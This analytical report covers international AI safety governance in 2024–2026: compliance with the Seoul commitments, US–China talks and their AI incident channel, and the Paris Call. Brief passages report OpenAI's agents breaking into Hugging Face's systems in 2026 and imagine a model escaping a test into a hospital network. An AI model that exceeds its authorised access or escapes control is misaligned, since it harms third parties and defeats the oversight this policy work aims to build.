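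Alibaba, Tencent, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Stability AI were all on the Bletchley guest list, but none was among the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. The Chinese government joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement that week. The signatory list later grew to twenty with Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, but DeepSeek never joined. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows an update with new names on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

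### What the companies delivered

Shortly after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen signatories had failed to meet at least one part of the promise by that deadline, and it singled out Mistral, Meta and xAI. Jimmy Pham, quoted in its press release, argued that governments and civil society had to make sure companies did not improve their reputations with safety promises they failed to keep.

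By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published and kept up to date by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

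Some of the published frameworks also lacked the promised contents. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. One of the nine came from Magic, which joined later, so only eight of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework with thresholds, the central element of what all sixteen had accepted in Seoul.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Low scores were to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so most could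 have improved a great deal by copying what others already did. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company broke a commitment. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was more generous on a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). He described most signatories as working hard on a new kind of risk management that was still experimental.

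Developers were slow to give government testers access to their models. In late April 2024, nearly six months after Bletchley, Politico found that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about this and about making commitments mandatory, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Google did share its Gemini model before release, but *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that testers received only a version with its safety training and filters in place. Such a test can show how the finished product behaves, but it is much less useful for finding out what the model could do for someone who removed the safeguards, which is what a threshold for dangerous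 capabilities is supposed to measure.

### The commitments in 2026

Outside testing had become more common by the summer of 2026, at least at the largest developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full safety framework sixteen months after the deadline.

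Signing in Seoul was a poor guide to a company's conduct. Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed, and their overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI and Mistral. Of the two that had not signed, Alibaba scored higher than both xAI and Mistral, and DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and one of its 37 indicators rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The grades therefore measure more than compliance with Seoul, but the missing frameworks are documented.

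The promise not to build or release a model that safeguards cannot make safe has fared worst. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but it allows companies to change their approaches, including on this point, if they publish their reasons. A company that does so can abandon this promise, the strictest it made in Seoul, and remain within the commitments.

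Legislators have since taken up these frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the AI Office a framework meeting set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation is still unclear. Because the fine depends on what the company wrote, the law gives cautious legal departments a reason to make as few commitments as possible that anyone could check.

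## United States–China talks on AI

On 14 May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI risk. They brought no developers and published no joint statement. A week later, however, the Chinese government did not join the texts agreed at the Seoul AI summit. The two governments have since discussed AI mostly within larger meetings of leaders or trade officials, and outsiders know about these exchanges from separate accounts that only partly agree.

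### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and President Xi had agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that government experts would discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both delegations therefore included officials who worked on domestic technology policy, but neither list includes a defence ministry, although each country had good reason to worry about the other's military use of AI.

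The meeting was closed, and each government issued its own readout. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan, reports the complaint that each side said it had made.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Safety | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
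| Who should set the rules | A growing global consensus, with no forum named | The United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" on China |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

The American and Chinese readouts closely match on tone and safety, probably because those lines commit neither government to anything. Each government published its own complaint about the other but left out the complaint it had received. The American readout gives no example of misuse, and neither government reported how the other had responded. The two readouts show roughly what was on the agenda, but not whether either delegation learned anything. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

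### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The presidents went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government again published its own readout, but this time both included agreed wording on nuclear weapons, so either government can now quote the other's readout back to it.

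The commitment covers only the decision to use a weapon. Software that interprets radar warnings or proposes targets could heavily influence that decision without breaking the commitment. It required little new from the United States, which had declared much the same in 2022 with Britain and France. Nobody outside a command post can check whether a government keeps such a promise. Its main value was that China had joined a position previously held only by others, and that later negotiators had agreed wording to build on.

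### September 2026: one dialogue, two names

The Trump administration moved the subject from technology officials to economic ones. On 20 September 2026, vice-premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation to trade talks in New York with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. The Xinhua report carried by China Daily has one sentence on AI, at the end. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called these talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry may have meant the first with this administration, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Bessent disclosed more, saying that the United States had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

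A vice-premier and a Treasury secretary can reach their leaders much more easily than the officials who met in Geneva, but they also bargain over tariffs and computer chips. One of Xi's main requests that week was for looser American controls on advanced chips. Two months later, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote an export rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. Bessent is therefore responsible for both the safety dialogue and some of the restrictions Beijing most wants lifted. That gives him something to trade, but a dispute over chips could also easily stop the safety talks.

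Trump gave little public sign of a deal. On the morning of 24 September, before he met Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the two-day summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

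Late that night the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and the Chinese government issued its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. They match almost word for word, so the two sides had probably negotiated a common text. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

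A journalist asked China's foreign ministry about the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the new term. The spokesperson answered that the leaders had discussed AI in depth and that China attached importance to the American usage (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). Chinese officials have not adopted the term themselves. In Xinhua's account of the leaders' next meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi warns about the risks of "artificial intelligence".

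This might be harmless courtesy, but the choice of term could matter in a dispute. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which nobody has built. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that an ordinary model had caused it and that the channel was only for superintelligence incidents. The best answer to that argument is that the White House habitually uses the term for all AI, though a definition in the text would have been stronger.

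American officials also limited what the dialogue could become. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This limit helps reconcile Trump's diplomacy with his speeches. He had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI at the UN, but this arrangement involves only two governments, and either can leave. States outside it raised their own objections at the UN.

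### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

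The following Sunday, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which covers the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the declaration on Monday, said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on Thursday, 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

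The talks produced no joint text on AI. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua separately reported that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but it did not list AI among the things they agreed on.

American accounts also differed. Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ could find no details of their content or timing, according to its report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a notable change from September, when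 Trump had written that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. He still objected to worldwide rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### What Bessent said the leaders had agreed

Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the claim as news of an agreement, as did many other outlets.

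Bessent described at least two different rules. Requiring a person in every military decision would rule out a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish, while a ban on autonomy in major actions might allow it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him giving a third version later in the interview, that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved. An officer could comply by approving an operation at dawn and letting the machines run it all day. Bessent introduced this version with the words "when it says that both sides agree", as if he were referring to a document. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and the White House did not answer Frudd's request for comment before publication.

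Chinese sources only partly support Bessent's claim. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the claim beside Xinhua's line that AI should remain "under human control", and its headline presents the two as one agreement. The two are compatible, but Xinhua's line does not mention weapons or armed forces. Xi had also used nearly the same words in Washington in September. No Chinese official appears to have publicly confirmed Bessent's version. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) took Trump's remark about safeguards from the American broadcaster CBS News.

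Another reason to doubt that Xi accepted a rule as broad as Bessent's is that neither government included it in its readout from Shenzhen, although in 2024 both governments' readouts contained a much narrower promise, about nuclear weapons alone. Bessent's rule would have extended that promise to every military decision. Trump and Xi were able to agree on written text, as they did in a declaration on nuclear risks issued the same day with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Most likely, Trump and Xi spoke warmly about human control in general, and Bessent, who had worked on the subject for months, heard or reported something more precise.

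### What an unwritten understanding can do

Even a loose understanding between leaders can be useful. Officials learn from it what they may discuss, so an American colonel can bring up limits on autonomous weapons with her Chinese counterpart without exceeding her instructions. Trump and Xi also have some reason to keep to it, because they meet often and each has a reputation with the other to protect. And in conversation, a leader can accept an idea that his generals would oppose if it were written down.

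But the Shenzhen understanding gives commanders no rule to follow. Suppose a group of Chinese drones rams an American patrol drone over a disputed reef without an operator's approval, and Washington complains that this breaks the understanding. Beijing could answer that the action was not major because nobody was hurt, that a human was involved because an officer launched the drones, or that Xi never accepted such a rule. A written text would have ruled out the last answer, and its drafters would have had to deal with the other two. In SALT, the negotiators at least recorded which positions both sides had accepted.

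Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether a person approved a strike or how long that person thought about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in every decision but contribute very little.

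The understanding also does not change the law in either country. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in the American armed forces, but Congress had passed neither. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, announced a new command to expand its use of drones and AI. The Treasury secretary described the Shenzhen understanding, but the commanders who would have to apply it do not report to him.

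### Whether anyone would pick up the phone

The incident channel is more concrete, since both governments announced it in writing. On 16 November, before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides had discussed the channel in September but had not put it into operation, and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. There appears to have been no announcement since then that the channel has opened.

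The governments also have not said what counts as an incident. The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In September, Bessent spoke of AI incidents related to national security. But in November he spoke of serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian-language account of his official text.

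The two descriptions would cover different events:

- **A model escapes.** An American model breaks out of a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. The November description covers this. Whether the September one does depends on whether a hospital matters to national security.
- **Criminals misuse a model.** A gang in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack an American bank. The model is Chinese, but if the gang downloaded it and ran it on its own machines, nobody in China may know about the attack.
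- **A test goes badly.** A developer finds that an unreleased model can break into power stations, and locks it away. Nothing has happened yet, so neither description clearly applies, although this might be the warning a foreign government would most like to have.

Bessent considers misuse an important case. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, so he presumably expects Beijing to make many of the calls.

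A warning that a model has escaped helps the other side shut down the affected machines and reduces the risk that it will mistake an accident for an attack. But the caller also has to disclose what the model can do and how its owners lost control of it. A government will be tempted to wait until it knows more, and by then the other side may have drawn its own conclusion. Agreeing in advance on a short first message, with details to follow, would make it easier to call early.

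The published description of the channel does not name an office that would answer a call. As long as the arrangement depends on Bessent and He, a warning may have to wait until one of them is awake, and a new Treasury secretary would have to rebuild the relationship. Military officials are setting up their own arrangements. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (2026), a summary of a South China Morning Post report, describes the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication between the two defence departments, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November. If an AI system caused a military accident, officials would first have to decide which of the two channels to use.

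The older military hotline is a discouraging precedent. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contacts through it remained limited. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy call in their title for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the hotline's history supports their argument. A channel that officials use every week for routine matters, such as comparing test methods, is more likely to work in an emergency than one reserved for emergencies.

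### The companies outside the channel

Bessent promised that each country would warn the other about its own models, but private companies own nearly all the American ones. No developer is a party to the dialogue or the channel. There is also little sign that executives took part in the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua names four officials on the Chinese side, including He, and adds "and others". Mint names Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, among those who travelled with Trump. Jensen Huang had favoured selling American chips to China, but he had just stepped down as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Bessent said his name did not come up.

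Developers would often be the first to know of an incident, because they hold the logs that record what a model did. But when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Still, only OpenAI could establish that its agents were responsible. Had the victim been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent those days believing that the American government had attacked it, and Washington could not have corrected the mistake until OpenAI had traced the attack.

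A channel without developers is therefore slower at both ends. An engineer in San Francisco has to persuade her managers and lawyers, who have to find the right American official, who has to reach Treasury Secretary Bessent's staff. Chinese officials then have to pass the message down to people who can act on it. Technical details, such as which account to block, tend to get lost along the way, and Bessent might know only that something serious has happened.

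The heads of two American developers had asked for something similar. On 23 September, three days after Bessent met He in New York, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei wanted a global alert system, but only after governments had made smaller agreements and found ways to verify them. Roytburg points out that strict testing and verification would also suit large companies that can afford them.

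There are good reasons to keep companies from using the line directly. A company that called Beijing could reveal an unpatched weakness, or say something that the Chinese government mistook for an official American position. It might also report a competitor's failures more readily than its own. The two governments could instead take responsibility for their companies, as states do under the chemical weapons treaty.

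That solution works only if companies must tell their own government promptly. California's law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk. They report to the state's emergency services office, which is not part of the channel to Beijing.

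## The Évian lunch and the Paris Call, 2026

The United States and China kept AI developers out of their talks, but France twice brought developers together with heads of government in 2026, first at a lunch during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June and then at a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The Paris meeting ended with the Paris Call, which six governments and ten companies signed.

### The lunch at Évian

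Besides Sam Altman of OpenAI, the guests included Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere. According to SecurityWeek, the heads of five smaller companies also came: Mistral of France, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of Britain. Every G7 country therefore had at least one company there. France probably wanted that balance, because technical importance alone would not explain the guest list. Synthesia makes video presenters and Black Forest Labs generates images, and neither is known for the general-purpose models that most worry governments.

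Gomez told the Associated Press that the guests discussed several ideas for cooperating on rules for AI, and that he thought they agreed that "we need something". He argued that democracies should build both the most capable and the second most capable AI, so that China would not hold second place. The argument was timely because the US government had just closed Anthropic's newest models to foreigners. It also served the interests of Cohere, which competes with much larger American developers.

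The lunch was an exchange of views rather than a negotiation, since no one has reported a proposal that each side could accept, amend or refuse. The executives pitched a forum for setting global standards, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. That comparison did not settle who would belong to the forum, what it could require of companies or who would pay for it. Saying "We need something" commits a government to even less. In Putnam's terms, there was nothing to take home to Level II, where a parliament or board could ratify or reject it. No joint text by the leaders and executives appears to have followed.

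Outsiders know about the conversation mainly from the companies. The OpenAI official told reporters about Altman's prominent place at the lunch, and Gomez described his own pitch. Both accounts may be accurate, but each makes the speaker's company look good, and neither shows which proposals the leaders disliked. The Paris Call nevertheless cites the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts that prepared the way for concrete cooperation, a claim readers have to take on trust.

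### Who took part in Paris

Ten governments, including France, joined the November meeting. ABC Color, summarising an Élysée communiqué, lists the heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was also leading the US side of the AI talks with China. The United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, sent representatives.

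Executives from seven companies took part, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. cash.ch also lists Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international report on AI risks, was among the researchers. If each of the 19 governments, organisations and companies had one person in the meeting, about thirty of the fifty or so participants were researchers, campaigners or officials, and reporters named few of them.

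Many participants joined by video. Bessent and the representatives of Bahrain and Sierra Leone dialled in, and the British readout, *PM call with President Macron of France*, describes "a call chaired by" Macron. A cap on delegation size or a restricted session would have been difficult to enforce, because a host can count the people in a room and ask advisers to leave, but can't tell how many are listening off camera in another capital.

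The French, British and Canadian governments do not appear to have said whether either existed. Nor do they appear to have named the people who drafted the Call. The host usually drafts, and there are some clues that France had a text ready and circulated it before or during the meeting:

- Japan received its invitation only in the second half of the previous week. That left almost no time for ten governments and a group of companies to write a text together.
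- Ten companies signed, but the communiqué counts executives from only seven in the meeting. If that count is right, at least three companies accepted a text without having taken part in the discussion.
- The Call presents its conclusions as the result of the meeting ("Today's discussions have highlighted three fundamental areas of consensus"), yet the signatories had accepted it by the same evening.

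The two governments published slightly different versions of the text. In the Élysée's English version, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" from the same sentence. The Canadian page is timed at 13:40, which would be 19:40 in Paris if it is Ottawa time, and the French page at 20:35. Canada may have posted an earlier draft while the wording was still changing that day.

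The word is missing from a passage that describes a consensus, so its absence doesn't change anyone's duties. But the rest of the Call contains little about checking that the parties have kept their promises. A company that resisted outside checks could point out that one signatory government's published version records no agreement that they are urgent.

### Who signed, and who only attended

The signatories on 9 November were:

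- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, which Bengio founded; SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, two groups that work on AI risk; and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

The United States attended but did not sign. The Canadian government's list leaves it out, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that Bessent took part but that his country was not a signatory. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part without signing. Macron therefore exaggerated when he posted that he had secured commitments "from everyone" (NDTV's translation), since four of the ten governments in the meeting did not sign any.

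Press reports conflict on whether Japan endorsed the Call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the first governments to endorse it, but Japan is not on the official list, and the Japanese press reported that Tokyo had decided not to join. According to Libnanews, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That may be why Japan did not join, since the Call's aim is a common framework.

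China did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. Google and Meta are the most notable absences among the companies, and Meta had attended the Évian lunch. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral signed even though, in the summer of 2026, it had still not published the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

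Only two of the ten companies on the list, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, are based in countries whose governments signed. The other eight are based in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy or Japan. Four of the six signatory governments have no company on the list. The companies have therefore promised to behave in certain ways under the oversight of national authorities, but most of the authorities with direct power over them have made no promises.

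Shortly before the Call, Carney announced that the Canadian government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere. The government is now Cohere's co-signatory and investor, and it would also have to respond if the company broke its commitments.

Canada's page describes the text as open to new endorsements and still being updated, but few seem to have followed. On 2 December, ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) still described the governments behind the Call as Canada, France and four others.

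### The clauses and the people they bind

The French presidency called the text the first to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, because companies had already made joint promises in Seoul. The text is new in that governments and companies signed the same document, whereas the hosts at Bletchley and in Seoul had kept the two groups' commitments separate.

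The signatories make three main commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and sharing information. The table breaks these into separate duties. None of the duties in the Élysée's communiqué has a deadline.

| Duty | Who accepts it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, developers and researchers together | Whether a framework appears |
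| Publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, in a shared public repository | All signatories | Who contributes, but not what they hold back |
| Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents | All signatories | Little, unless an incident becomes public in another way |
| Open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Whether a channel exists |
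| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | Whether a report exists, and whether later evidence contradicts it |
| Let qualified independent experts evaluate models | Developers | Whether named experts confirm that they had access |
| Set up mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Nothing directly; a regulator or evaluator would have to test them |
| Strengthen internal oversight | Developers | Whatever the company chooses to describe |
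| Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders | Governments | Whether the law changes |

**Independent evaluation.** The signatories want common technical standards and test methods, especially for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They expect help from an existing international network of government AI testing bodies. Common methods would help because results are hard to compare now. One company might have chemists question its model about nerve agents for a week, while another gives its model a multiple-choice test. Both could report a low risk, but only the first would have learned much about what a determined person could get out of the model.

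The Call also asks for third-party evaluation that is "credible, competent and independent". The published summaries do not specify who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them or how deep their access to a model would be. Limits on access have already restricted what Britain's institute could learn from testing Google's Gemini.

**Publication of results.** Governments and companies agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. A shared repository could include test protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. But alarming results are the most likely to be sensitive. Suppose a company runs 20 evaluations, and three show that its model can break into industrial control systems. It has a good reason to keep those three private, because the details could help an attacker, but the repository would then show only the 17 reassuring results. If companies also had to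 publish the number and subjects of the evaluations they withheld, readers would at least know that the record was incomplete.

The signatories of the Paris Call promise to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They promise only to study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Having companies as signatories could help most with these alerts. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both signatories, and in July 2026 Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. With a working alert system, Hugging Face could have immediately sent technical details privately to every large developer, and each could have searched its own logs the same day. To set up such a system, the signatories would have to agree on what counts as serious, how fast a company must report and who receives the report.

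Governments intend to let whistleblowers report systemic risks confidentially and without fear of reprisal. France could protect an employee of Mistral in Paris, but most of the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. A Norwegian office could receive a report from an engineer in San Francisco and act on it, but she would depend on American law for protection against dismissal.

Under the shutdown clause, developers agree to set up mechanisms for interrupting their models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although customers such as hospitals may suffer if it does. If it has released the model's weights for download, it cannot switch off the copies running on other people's machines. Mistral and Black Forest Labs have released models in this way, and Hugging Face's main business is hosting such models. The clause as summarised requires that the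 mechanism exist, but does not settle when a company must use it or whether a government can order it to.

Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. With a cap on damages, a developer would know the most it could lose, but victims of a large disaster might recover only part of their losses. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would protect victims better, but insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Damages may also be hard to collect across borders. If an American model disabled a Finnish hospital, a Finnish court could award damages, but the hospital might need an American court to collect them.

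All signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment is only as strong as those standards, and a company whose government has set none can comply by doing nothing new. A company that operates in a stricter country would normally have to follow that country's rules whether or not it had signed.

### The complaint that the Call lacks teeth

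CeSIA, a French AI safety group that did not sign the Call, said it was too weak, Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. She noted that the text sets no risk thresholds shared by all developers. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to set their own, and the Call refers to those commitments as groundwork.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said the promises might have little effect unless the United States and China joined.

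Neither the Élysée nor any signatory company appears to have answered CeSIA directly. Carney came closest on 2 December, when he acknowledged that the American administration took a different position but said that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supported such initiatives. This is a fair defence of the format, since a voluntary text could cover OpenAI in California when a treaty among the six governments could not. Voluntary promises can also serve as a basis for law, as the Seoul commitments did when the EU and California later required large developers to produce safety frameworks.

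Even so, the critics have the stronger case on the text itself. The signatories in Paris could have followed the Seoul example and set a date for opening the repository, or for the first public reports, without making anything legally binding. Because they set no date, a company that has done nothing by the end of 2027 can still say it is working on it.

On 30 November, the government of Canada, one of the signatories, revealed that it had detected unauthorised access to its networks, apparently with the help of AI tools. The next day it confirmed that the intruders had stolen information, and the departments affected included defence and foreign affairs. Carney said he had discussed the problem with Trump, Macron and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He called for international coordination, which suggests that three weeks after the Call the signatories had built little of the alert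 system they had promised.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Carney also pointed to the next step, Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to reach a wider agreement on AI, a plan he announced on 22 September, several weeks before the Paris meeting. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he presented Britain as an "honest broker" and took as his model the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups settled principles for each country to put into effect.

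Carney's comparison at Évian was with the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in the same period, in 2009. One weakness of the precedent is that most governments already licensed and supervised their banks and could order them to follow an agreed principle, while few have comparable powers over AI developers. The financial crisis had also already happened, and every leader in the room had seen what it cost.

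Burnham gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He hopes that G20 leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in that city, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. It would rest on four guardrails, as 10 Downing Street set them out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
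2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first three closely resemble the Paris Call's clauses on shutdown, incident reports and evaluation, so disagreement over the aims probably does not explain why Britain stayed out. The British government has not given a public reason. It may have wanted to stay free to pursue its own text, or to avoid committing to one that the United States had declined.

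With a G20 agreement, Burnham would exchange the small group of willing governments that signed in Paris for a larger one that includes both leading AI powers, the United States and China. Four of the six Paris signatories, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, have no G20 seats of their own. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text or insist on weakening it. American officials have already said they will not accept a drift towards global governance.

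Companies would probably play a smaller part than in Paris. Burnham consulted Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before he spoke to the MPs, and has asked developers to work with Britain's AI Security Institute. But he has insisted that elected governments must make the fundamental decisions. If he holds to that, developers would advise on the Manchester Compact without signing it, much as chemical companies advised on the weapons treaty.

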